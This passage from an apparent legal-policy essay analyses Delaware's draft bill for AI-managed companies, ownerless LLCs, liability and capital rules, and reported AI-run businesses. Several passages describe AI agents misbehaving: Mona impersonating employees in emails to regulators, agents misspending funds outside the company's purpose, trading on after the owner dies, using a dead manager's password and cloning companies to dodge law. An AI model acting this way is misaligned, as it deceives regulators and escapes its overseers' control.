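2. The second AIC owns another LLC, which is the member of the first AIC.

Every AIC in this circle has an eligible member, but no human owns any part of it. The text allows this because it sets no test for who owns the member. However, both companies would need the committee to admit them, and the committee can add its own conditions for applicants. An obvious condition would be to require each applicant to name the people who ultimately own it.

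A purpose trust could sit at the top in much the same way. An ordinary purpose trust is not an eligible member, but its trustee could own an LLC that is. Suppose a Delaware purpose trust owns the LLC that owns the translation business, and the founder's cousin is the enforcer. If the agent misspends $150,000, the cousin has to press the trustee, who then has to make the LLC get the AIC to sue. If the enforcer's post is vacant, or the enforcer has no duty to act, the AIC still has a member but may have nobody behind it who cares about the loss. The trustee does have one reason to pay attention, because the LLC may have to put more money into the AIC.

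The rules work better when a human owner dies unexpectedly. If the founder owned the LLC personally, the founder's executor has the usual 90 days to continue it and find it a new member. If the executor does so, the AIC continues with a new human behind it. Otherwise, the LLC dissolves, which ends its membership of the AIC, and the AIC dissolves too.

Someone then has to close the business. The last member's legal representative "may" do this but doesn't have to. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver for good cause, though the draft doesn't specify who can ask for one. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time if that would preserve the value of its assets. An AI manager could use that provision to keep the business running for a while, particularly if no one had told the registered agent about the last member's death.

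A living owner may also neglect the AIC or stop paying debts. Someone who wins a judgment against the owner can have the AIC's payouts redirected to them. If those payouts won't cover the debt in a reasonable time, a court can order the sale of the owner's interest to an eligible buyer. Having just paid for the AIC, the new owner would probably want to find out what happened to the $150,000.

### Records, knowledge and intent

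The agent must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The sandbox rules define records to include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. The member must keep the business records of the test for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The member can see any record the AIC maintains, and the Secretary of State can inspect the member's records on request.

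This would be much better than a blockchain, which shows only that money moved. But the agent still writes the records, and the draft doesn't require anyone to check them against bank statements, so a vague entry like "language data" could go unquestioned.

Claimants also face the problem of proving a state of mind. A person who sues for fraud, for example, ordinarily has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care. Judges infer this from what human managers wrote and did, but it is much less clear what it would take to show that software knew or intended something. The draft deals with this through two presumptions:

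- The agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or retains, or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
- The agent intended whatever it did, along with the consequences that an ordinarily prudent human being would have foreseen.

In the example of the mistranslated medicine label, if the original label gave the correct dosage, the agent had that fact, so the court would start by presuming that the AIC knew it. The injured stranger would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The AIC could presumably offer evidence to the contrary, but the draft doesn't specify what would be enough.

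The first presumption could also be too broad. A model trained on a large part of the internet can derive a great many facts, including some no human manager would have thought to look up. If an obscure foreign news article in the training data reported that a supplier had cheated its customers, a court might presume that the AIC knew this when it signed the contract.

Neither presumption applies to the member, so a claimant who wants the member's own money has to show separately what the member knew or should have known.

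Another rule on knowledge could help recover the $150,000. The draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings, including its stated purpose. Someone who received a payment plainly outside that purpose would find it hard to argue that they didn't know anything was wrong. But the rule is harsh on a small supplier who never read the certificate.

### The capital test

The member must start the AIC with enough cash or similar assets to make it "adequately capitalized", and must add more whenever it falls short. The company has to be able to continue in business and pay its debts on time, and have sufficient capital for the kind of business it does. It must also pass two tests with numbers in them:

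- Its total assets must be greater than its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, meaning debts that it will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit.
- Its cash and cash equivalents must at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the translation business has assets of $400,000, of which $120,000 is cash. The business owes $250,000, including the supplier's $60,000 invoice. It needs assets of more than $350,000 and cash of at least $100,000, so it passes both tests.

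Then the injured stranger threatens to sue for $300,000. The business thinks the claim has a 30% chance of succeeding, so it values the claim at $90,000. Liabilities rise to $340,000, so the business now needs more than $440,000 in assets, and the member must add more than $40,000.

The draft doesn't explain how to value a contingent claim. If the business had to count the full $300,000, the member would owe more than $250,000, over six times as much. An owner who keeps the company just above the line would prefer the lower figure, and the agent that prepares the accounts may also estimate the odds.

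| Situation | Liabilities | Assets must exceed | Actual assets | Member must add more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stranger's claim | $250,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Claim valued at $90,000 | $340,000 | $440,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Claim valued at $300,000 | $550,000 | $650,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| No claim, but the agent misspends $150,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

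The last row shows the test's most useful effect. When the agent misspends $150,000, the member has to replace more than $100,000 of it, even if no one can prove that the payment was outside the company's purpose. If the member refuses, a creditor can enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf, and the money goes back into the company. The unpaid supplier might well do so. No purpose trust or DAO statute described so far gives an ordinary creditor a comparable right against the person at the top.

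The cash test can catch a problem earlier. If the agent spends $25,000 on equipment worth $25,000, total assets stay at $400,000, but cash falls to $95,000. The member must then add at least $5,000, or have the business sell something.

Capital also affects whether claimants can recover from the member directly. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that the draft shields the member from the AIC's debts unless the member fails to capitalize it or uses it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft's wording on undercapitalization is narrower. Even in an underfunded AIC, membership alone doesn't make the member liable. The member only loses a defense against the arguments that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or was acting as the member's agent, and a claimant would still have to win one of those arguments.

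The defense depends on the company's capital when the alleged act took place. The business had $400,000 and needed just over $350,000 when it mistranslated the label, so the member could probably rely on the defense against the stranger even after failing to add the $40,000. A customer harmed a month later could argue that the company was underfunded by then.

Under the draft, the member is liable, regardless of the AIC's capital, if the member caused or allowed business that the member "knew or should have known" was outside the AIC's purpose. This sensibly stops an inattentive owner from escaping liability by never reading the records. The draft doesn't specify to whom the member is liable. If that means the AIC's creditors, the rule won't help when the company has paid all its bills and only money meant for the purpose is missing.

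### Who could act, and who could sue the member

The draft gives powers to several people besides the member:

| Who | What they can find out | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Any record the AIC maintains | Replace the agent, dissolve the company, sue in its name |
| Creditor | The public filings; no special right to the agent's records | Enforce the member's duty to add capital; ask the court to dissolve the company |
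| Secretary of State | The member's records, on request | Suspend or end the test, order the company dissolved, or ask the court to dissolve it |
| Attorney General | Complaints, and records the committee obtains | Ask the court to dissolve the company; enforce consumer protection and criminal law |
| Court of Chancery | Whatever the parties put in evidence | Dissolve the company or choose another remedy; appoint a receiver |

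A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the court to dissolve the AIC if it lacks capital, acts outside its purpose, breaks the law or has had no agent for 30 days. The court can order something less drastic instead. For the misspent $150,000, it might order the member to replace the agent. The supplier could start this process without being an owner or proving a personal right to the $150,000.

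An injured stranger is in a weaker position until a court awards damages. The draft doesn't define "creditor", and the AIC might argue that someone with an unproven claim isn't one. The company's duty to explain that it is a temporary experiment, and where to complain, covers only counterparties, so someone who reads a medicine label at home may not know that an AIC translated it.

The draft is weakest when the member is the wrongdoer. The member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, but under the draft "only the member" may bring an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If the member takes $150,000 out of the company for a holiday home, the member decides whether to bring the company's resulting claim.

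In a company with one owner and no unpaid debts, this may not matter much, because the owner is mostly taking their own money. It matters when there isn't enough left to pay the creditors. They can demand that the member restore the missing capital or ask for dissolution, after which a receiver could probably pursue the member, though the word "only" might give the member an argument even against the receiver. It also matters when the member is an LLC owned by a purpose trust, because the loss then falls on the trust's purpose. If the LLC's manager takes the money, the trustee would have to replace the manager before the AIC could sue.

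Selling the company doesn't fully solve the problem either. The buyer, as the new member, could have the AIC sue the old member, but the draft also makes the buyer liable for all the old member's obligations, possibly including the debt the AIC is suing over.

The same provision conflicts with how supporters describe the AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that it can sue at the agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. But under the text, the agent apparently can't file one. If a customer refuses to pay for a translation, the member has to start the case. This is a useful safeguard against an agent that sues people indiscriminately, but an AIC whose member has vanished may be unable to collect its debts until someone takes charge of closing it.

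Officials therefore have an important role, and the draft makes their decisions hard to challenge. If the Secretary of State suspends a test, the owner can appeal to the committee she chairs. The committee's decision is final, as is its decision to admit or reject an applicant. The state's administrative procedure law, which normally allows people to challenge agency decisions in court, doesn't apply. A customer who thought the committee had ignored an obvious danger would have no clear way to make it act, but could still sue the AIC.

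The public would also have trouble finding out whether the committee was doing its job. Records that applicants and members submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, though officials could share them with other agencies, auditors and grand juries. Complaints and investigation results would stay out of the public record even when officials shared them, and the member generally could not make them public. The committee would have to publish a final report, but it could take up to six months after the last test ended.

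Some of this could reasonably stay confidential, since companies might not report problems candidly if competitors could read the reports. But customers also learn from complaints that others have been cheated. The committee could publish a short list of complaints and suspensions without revealing anyone's software.

### The argument over Delaware's bill

Supporters say the AIC follows earlier company forms, such as the public benefit corporation, that were contested at first and later widely adopted. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach if the United States doesn't offer them a legal form. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went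 wrong.

The threat of moving offshore is somewhat credible because founders can choose where to form a company. But the founders most likely to worry about being identified have little reason to apply for a program that requires capital, records and a named owner. The sandbox would probably attract more responsible businesses, so its results may be a poor guide to how AICs would behave if anyone could form one.

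Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The official who would suspend a dangerous AIC therefore also hopes the form succeeds.

Critics disagree about how much the liability shield would protect owners. Ann Lipton, a law professor who writes about corporate governance, has questioned whether it would protect them as intended (reported in Jenkins, 2026, *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*). The draft gives some grounds for that doubt, because it allows other laws to hold members liable for their own conduct. The member of an AIC chooses the agent and can change how it is built and trained, so a stranger injured in California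 could sue the member for carelessly choosing a bad translator. Because that claim would be based on the member's own conduct, it would not depend on how much capital the AIC had.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite concern. He told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and that its sponsors had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Both criticisms could be right, because the shield might defeat many claims by unpaid suppliers, who dealt with the company and can't easily show that its owner was careless, but protect the owner much less against claims by people with physical injuries.

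On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Comer described an investigation into potential harm and a lack of transparency. He asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

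Given the role of Nay's company, it is fair to ask whether industry wanted the bill. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for it. In April the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox plan.

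Comer's inquiry may not last long. Robert Garcia, the committee's incoming Democratic chair, is already preparing investigations of the president's allies, according to Sprunt (2026) in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*. Garcia could still take an interest in Delaware, but he has no obligation to continue Comer's inquiry.

Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of November 19, 2026. It needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. After enactment, the program could take six months to open. So nobody has formed an AIC, and legislators could still fix the gap in who can sue the member.

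### The A-corp

With an AIC, a claimant knows whom to sue but not how to work out which agent did what. The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is an academic proposal by Arbel et al. (2026) that focuses on this problem. Humans own an A-corp and AI systems run it. Like an AIC, it can own property, make contracts and go to court.

*How to Count AIs* considers a case in which AI agents working over a network commit crimes that nobody intended. The user is at best vaguely aware of what happened, and several developers may have built the systems involved. A court has to know which AI took which action before it can hold anyone responsible. That is harder than identifying a human employee, because the same software can run as many copies at once, and agents can divide a job among themselves.

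The paper separates two problems. "Thin" identity concerns the link between an AI's action and a human being. The A-corp provides this link by having a human owner, so a supplier who signs a contract with an A-corp's agent knows who ultimately owns the business. "Thick" identity concerns the AI side, where the law needs a stable unit with consistent goals that can respond to the threat of a penalty.

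The authors expect AI systems to sort themselves into such units, without a regulator doing it for them. An A-corp owns the resources that its AIs need to achieve their goals, such as money for computing power. If one AI's goal is to expand a translation business and another would spend the money on something unrelated, sharing a bank account is bad for both, so each has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time, the authors argue, incentives and selection would leave A-corps that each behave like a single actor. Such an actor would lose resources if it had to pay damages, so it would take care to avoid liability.

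This gives one answer to the complaint that an AI agent has nothing to lose. The agent has no savings, but it depends on the company's money to get anything done. The argument requires agents to have fairly stable goals and to understand how a judgment would affect them. Because it is a prediction about how A-corps as a group would develop over time, it is less help to the first supplier who deals with a badly organized one.

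The agents' goals can also be coherent without matching the owner's. A group of agents could all agree to spend $150,000 on something outside the translation business. The threat of liability might make them careful to pay the supplier and the injured stranger, who can sue, but it gives them no comparable reason to stick to translation if the owner never checks.

If the owner dies, the A-corp's link to a human being leads to an estate. The supplier can still sue the A-corp, and its agents still have money to lose, so that part of the design could keep working for some time. But a stable A-corp is less attractive once it has no owner, because agents with their own resources may carry on for years. Delaware's draft handles this better, because an AIC that loses its member also loses the right to do anything except close down.

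### States that deny AI legal status

The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah that deny AI legal personhood would not directly prohibit an AIC, because the company is the legal person. A Utah judge might still object to the draft's use of the word "person" for an AI manager. But the presumptions about knowledge apply to the AIC as well as to the agent, so the judge could usually decide a case by asking only what the company knew.

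An AIC might face a more technical question in Idaho, because it would be newer than the entities whose status Idaho law expressly protects. It could probably argue successfully that it doesn't need that protection, since it is a company with a human or corporate owner and no one is claiming that the software is a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. Nobody could form an AIC in Ohio under that rule. A Delaware AIC doing business in Ohio would argue that Delaware law governs its management under the internal affairs doctrine, and an Ohio court would have to decide whether Ohio's policy was strong enough to override the doctrine.

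These measures mainly stop the agent from becoming the owner. They don't supply a new claimant when an owner disappears. Suppose the founder had run the translation business without a company and then died. The $400,000 would belong to the founder's estate, however long the agent had managed it, and the executor could demand it from the bank. If the money is in a memberless entity, the entity still owns it, and a law against AI personhood doesn't give the entity an owner. Kentucky's proposed rule on criminal liability can be applied only if there is a living person to prosecute.

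A ban on AI managers would help a little more, because a human would have to hold the post and could owe duties to the company. If that person died, the post would be empty, and a bank that knew this would have good reason to stop accepting instructions. But until the bank found out, an agent that still had the dead manager's password could go on approving payments in the manager's name.

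## Creditors, injured strangers and regulators as enforcers

Anyone an entity has injured or failed to pay can sue it, even if it has no owner, because the claim belongs to the person suing. The translation business has $250,000 left after its AI agent misspent $150,000. It owes the supplier $60,000, and the stranger injured by the mistranslated label claims $300,000.

### From an unpaid bill to the bank account

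A supplier suing an American LLC with no members for breach of contract can deliver the court papers to the LLC's registered agent. If the LLC no longer has one, perhaps because nobody paid the agent's annual fee, many states let the supplier serve the secretary of state instead.

The LLC can't refuse to pay on the grounds that no human agreed to the purchase. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, upholds contracts made through an "electronic agent" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The purchase should be easy to attribute to the LLC, since it let the agent do its buying.

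American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, whom the agent could hire. If the agent ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, as happened to Ooki DAO, and the supplier can then collect $60,000 from the LLC's bank account. A supplier who has won can also demand financial records to locate the money. The bank's records would show the $150,000 payment, but a supplier who can collect the full $60,000 has no reason to ask what it was for.

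An injured stranger's case is slower because the stranger must prove that the LLC was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The agent can keep spending in the meantime, since American courts rarely freeze a defendant's money before judgment just because it might be gone later.

If the stranger wins $300,000 before the supplier has collected, the LLC owes $360,000 and can't pay. The creditors could ask a court to appoint a receiver, or try to force the LLC into bankruptcy. Forcing a company into bankruptcy normally takes three creditors, but one is enough if the company has fewer than twelve. The petitioning creditors' claims must be beyond genuine dispute, so the supplier could petition but the stranger would have to win in court first. Creditors can't force a charity into bankruptcy, and an ordinary trust can't go bankrupt at all.

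Bankruptcy would put a human trustee in control instead of the agent. The trustee can examine the accounts and bring the LLC's own claims, including any claim over the $150,000. If that claim fails, the supplier and the stranger share the $250,000 in proportion to what they are owed, so the supplier gets about $41,700 and the stranger about $208,300, before costs. If the claim recovers the full $150,000, both can be paid in full, with $40,000 left before costs.

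Creditors can sometimes sue the recipient of a payment directly. Most states let them recover money that a debtor paid out without getting reasonably equivalent value, if the debtor was insolvent or the payment made it so. The entity's purpose is irrelevant to this test. If the agent spent the $150,000 on a fairly priced racehorse, the payment would ordinarily stand. If it paid $150,000 for translations worth $15,000, the creditors might recover most of the money, even though the LLC's purpose is translation. They would need to show that the stranger's claim already existed at the time of the payment, because the LLC was still solvent afterward if it owed only the supplier's bill.

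The stranger can also complain to a regulator, which can act without a contract or an injury of its own. A consumer protection agency can seek penalties or an order to stop, and the complaint costs the stranger almost nothing. A single lawsuit can cover many companies, and the Colorado Attorney General (2026) named dozens in one Denver case. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could avoid accountability by cloning themselves. A lawsuit that covers many companies could be useful against that risk.

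### Too little to lose

An entity can also be too poor for a lawsuit to deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can lose only $30,000.

Suppose the translation business, with its original $400,000, takes on work that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000. But the business can lose only $400,000, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $4,000.

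A pharmacist could check the translations for $20,000 and halve the risk. This would reduce expected harm by $50,000, so it is worth doing. But it would reduce the business's expected liability by only $2,000, so a business run only for profit won't hire the pharmacist.

In Shavell's model, a person spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes

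*x* + *p(x)* × *h*.

A person with assets *y* instead minimizes

*x* + *p(x)* × the smaller of *y* and *h*.

When *y* is less than *h*, the person stops spending on care too early.

The result depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the business pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so hiring the pharmacist would remove its liability. Shavell therefore found the problem less severe under negligence.

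| Assets of the business | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Would it pay $20,000 for the pharmacist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | No |
| $3 million | $15,000 | $30,000 | Only under negligence |
| $5 million | $25,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

The business would need more than $4 million before the check paid for itself under strict liability, and more than $2 million under negligence.

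Low assets also encourage people to take on work they should refuse. If the label work earned $30,000 a year, the business would come out $26,000 ahead after its expected liability, but society would be $70,000 worse off.

These calculations assume that whoever makes the decisions cares about losing the money. In a memberless entity nobody owns the $400,000, so even a $4,000 expected loss may not affect the agent's decisions unless its goals include protecting the fund.

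### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that when AI agents carry out financial transactions or take significant risks, the law needs several conditions to work, and one is making sure that funds exist. Insurance and minimum capital are the two obvious ways to provide those funds.

The translation business would have little reason to buy insurance, so the law would have to require it. At a price that just covers expected claims, a $10 million policy would cost $100,000, and about $96,000 of that would go toward harm the business itself could never have paid for.

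Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. In one example, a business can spend $20,000 to have a pharmacist check labels. If the insurer can confirm the checks, it can halve the $100,000 premium. The business then saves more than it spends, so its interests match society's. Even a $5 million policy would be enough, because the checks would cut the premium from $50,000 to $25,000, which is still a larger saving than their cost.

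If the insurer can't observe how much care a business takes, insurance can weaken the business's incentive to be careful. The premium stays the same whether or not the business takes a precaution such as hiring a pharmacist, and the insurer pays for any accident. Shavell concluded that a minimum asset requirement may be better in that case.

A minimum asset requirement works mainly by keeping out the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. In Shavell's model, it doesn't make anyone already above the minimum more careful. It can also exclude useful businesses, such as a new firm whose translations would be worth far more than the risk they create, but which has neither $10 million in assets nor $100,000 for an insurance premium. Shavell therefore found that the best minimum is lower than the full possible harm. Delaware's draft bill requires AICs to hold capital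 and makes the member add money if the company falls short.

For a memberless entity, insurance has an advantage that Shavell's model doesn't address. The insurer would lose its own money after an accident, so it would be one of the few outsiders with a financial reason to inspect the business and watch the agent before anything went wrong. It can also refuse to renew the policy. But an insurer that covers injuries cares about the medicine labels and has little reason to ask whether $150,000 went to the right purpose.

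### Claims against the people behind an entity

When the entity can't pay, the stranger will look for someone else who can, such as an owner whom a court might hold liable by piercing the veil. Courts usually require evidence that the owner treated the company as an extension of themselves, for example by mixing its money with their own, and that respecting the company's separate existence would lead to fraud or injustice. Showing that the company had too little capital helps the claimant but is rarely enough alone.

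If nobody owns the company, a court has no owner whose assets it could reach. The best alternative is to argue that someone was the owner in substance. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court in New York treated a software developer as the "equitable owner" of the company that sold the software, even though the developer held no shares, because the developer controlled the company and took much of its money. The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the developer had used that control to wrong the person suing.

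A founder who formally withdraws from an LLC but keeps instructing the agent and taking money out could face the same argument. The argument would probably fail against a founder who has really given up both control and profits. If the agent has moved money between several companies that it runs as one business, a court may treat them as one, but the claimant can then collect only what those companies own.

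An injured person can sue a founder or developer for their own carelessness even if the AI-run entity has no owner. For example, the founder may have released an agent to translate medicine labels without testing it, or the developer may have sold it for that work knowing that it confused milligrams with micrograms. California already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature (2025) explains in its analysis of Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316).

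California's AB 316 stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

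AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a claim, so an injured stranger still has to prove carelessness. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A founder might still win if they tested the agent thoroughly and it failed only after another company replaced the underlying model.

AB 316 also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the misspent $150,000 harmed the business. A supplier whose bill was paid couldn't use the statute to sue over that loss. But if a bankruptcy trustee sued the founder on behalf of the business, the business would be the plaintiff, and the founder couldn't simply answer that the agent had acted alone.

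Other courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and made the airline pay.

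That ruling helped the customer because Air Canada had money. The law firm Gamma Law expects American courts to treat an AI wallet's transaction as the user's own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. If the user is a memberless LLC, this makes the LLC responsible, which the supplier had already established, and gives the stranger no one else to collect from.

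People in a DAO without a legal form may be personally liable as partners, but a registered LLC normally prevents that.

### Whose name is on the record

Before suing someone behind an entity, a claimant has to find out who that person is. Several American rules put a name on record, but few of them help the public.

| Record | Whose name is on it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| State company filing | A registered agent, which may be a firm | Anyone |
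| Application for a tax number | A human "responsible party" | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
| Bank account | A human "control person" and anyone who owns 25% or more | The bank, and others with legal authority to demand it |
| Federal ownership report | Nobody, for a company formed in the United States | Not applicable |

The registered agent may know nothing about the business beyond an email address for forwarding court papers. If that address belongs to the AI agent, a human may never see the papers.

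A company that wants an employer identification number (EIN), which it uses for taxes, normally applies on Form SS-4 and names a responsible party, a human who ultimately controls the company. The IRS expects companies to report a change of responsible party within 60 days. An LLC's founder can truthfully give their own name, but after the founder withdraws, there may be no human the LLC can truthfully name. The IRS does look for false applications, and its staff manual, *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), has updated guidance on referring suspicious forms. But tax information is confidential, so a creditor such as a supplier can't simply ask the IRS for the responsible party's name.

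Banks ask for more information. Thrivent Bank's *Business Account Checklist* requires an LLC to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it, as well as a control person, meaning an individual with significant responsibility for controlling it. In *Who's Behind the Business?*, Vantage Bank asks for these people's dates of birth, addresses, tax numbers and photo identification. A memberless LLC could leave the list of owners blank but would still have to name a control person.

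An AI agent can do most of the remaining paperwork. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, published by Meow, which sells such a service, describes a founder who let the AI system Claude form a Delaware LLC. The founder verified their identity by phone, with a driver's license and a selfie, and called this the "only human-touch step".

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies except foreign ones that register to do business in the United States. The public never had access to the reports, so the change matters less to a supplier than to the police.

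### Which human stood behind Manfred?

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company and obtained an EIN. The first-hand account is ClawBank's post on X. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio in that post and said no one had directly instructed Manfred to form a company.

Much of the coverage went further. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain services company, says no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026) says the company belongs to the agent itself, but also that the law requires a human to co-sign the initial filing. Neither reproduces the Ohio registration or the tax form. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is more cautious and describes what Manfred "purportedly" did.

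No human has been publicly identified as the responsible party. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, is the obvious candidate, but the reports name Conder only as the project's developer. BlockEden.xyz points out that ClawBank must either have given the IRS the name of Conder or another human, or have submitted an inaccurate form. If it named a human, the tax record would show a human in control of this "zero-human company". Otherwise, the EIN would show only that an online form had accepted false information.

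An EIN also proves less than some of the coverage suggests. It identifies a company for tax purposes and doesn't show who owns it.

JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have a bank account before it registered the company. If so, the account must originally have been in someone else's name, since an AI agent can't own one. BlockEden.xyz says the account is in the LLC's name and notes that the bank would have needed a human's identity documents unless it made an exception that nobody has explained. BlockEden.xyz also raises concerns about the Corporate Transparency Act, but an Ohio company no longer has to report its owners under that law.

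Conder's later description of ClawBank's agents also suggests that a human set them going. According to Unchained, Conder said of two agents that signed a contract over a logo, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something."

Redwerk, a software company that sells AI audits, asks in its blog post *Responsibility Gap* (2026) whom a customer would serve with legal papers if an AI-run company broke a contract, and whose insurance would pay. For an Ohio LLC, the customer would normally serve its registered agent, which Ohio calls a statutory agent. It is unknown whether Aineko has insurance.

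The authorities can learn whom to question from the name on a tax form. But even if Conder's name is on every form, that wouldn't make Conder liable for Aineko's debts or give Conder a member's right to sue on the company's behalf. Any duties Conder might owe the company as its owner or manager would come from company law and the operating agreement.

### Spending outside the purpose

Once the supplier and the stranger have been paid, they would lack standing to sue over $150,000 that the agent spent on racehorses. The IRS would seek any tax due on the racehorses' winnings, and the bank would check that the payment wasn't money laundering, but neither is responsible for making sure the business sticks to translation.

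Company law used to give outsiders more say over a company's purpose. Under the ultra vires doctrine, a company or its trading partner could escape a contract by showing that the contract fell outside the company's stated purpose. The doctrine was unfair to people who had relied on the contract, and modern statutes have largely abolished it. Under Delaware's corporation law, only a shareholder, the corporation itself (including through a receiver) or the attorney general can now object that the corporation exceeded its powers.

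When an AI agent runs a corporation with no shareholders, the remaining enforcers are a receiver and the attorney general. A receiver normally arrives only after creditors have gone unpaid. Delaware's attorney general can act earlier, and can also ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse or misuse of its powers. That power is better suited to a company set up for fraud than to one that paid its bills but also bought a racehorse. The attorney general would also have to learn of the purchase, and the supplier who saw it in the bank records may have little reason to report it, having already been paid.

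## What changes when the manager is an AI system

Lawmakers and judges designed the mechanisms above for human managers, who can lose savings or go to prison, can answer questions under oath, and will usually obey a judge. An AI agent does not fit this description, so even an enforcer with every legal power may be unable to use those powers against it.

### AI agents that have run a shop and a café

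Some of the most detailed public evidence about AI managers comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, its San Francisco shop, and gave the agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitored the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the experiment as backed by Anthropic.

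KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders within two weeks of the shop's opening in April 2026. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By August, the shop had not made a profit.

That month Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but stopped applying it, and had responded to the lateness only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Humans at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

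Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, as manager and a budget of $21,000. By May 12 the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an earlier order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it.

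Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

One company has run these two businesses for less than a year, with no human-run shops for comparison, and a newer model might do better. The ownerless case also remains untested, because Andon Labs signed both leases and, as Stan reports, formally employs everyone who works at the shop, on guaranteed pay. A landlord or an unpaid worker can therefore sue an ordinary company. Andon Labs also watches its agents closely, because that is the purpose of the experiment. If a purpose trust had owned the shop and its enforcer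 had read only the annual accounts, probably nobody would have reminded Luna of the attendance policy.

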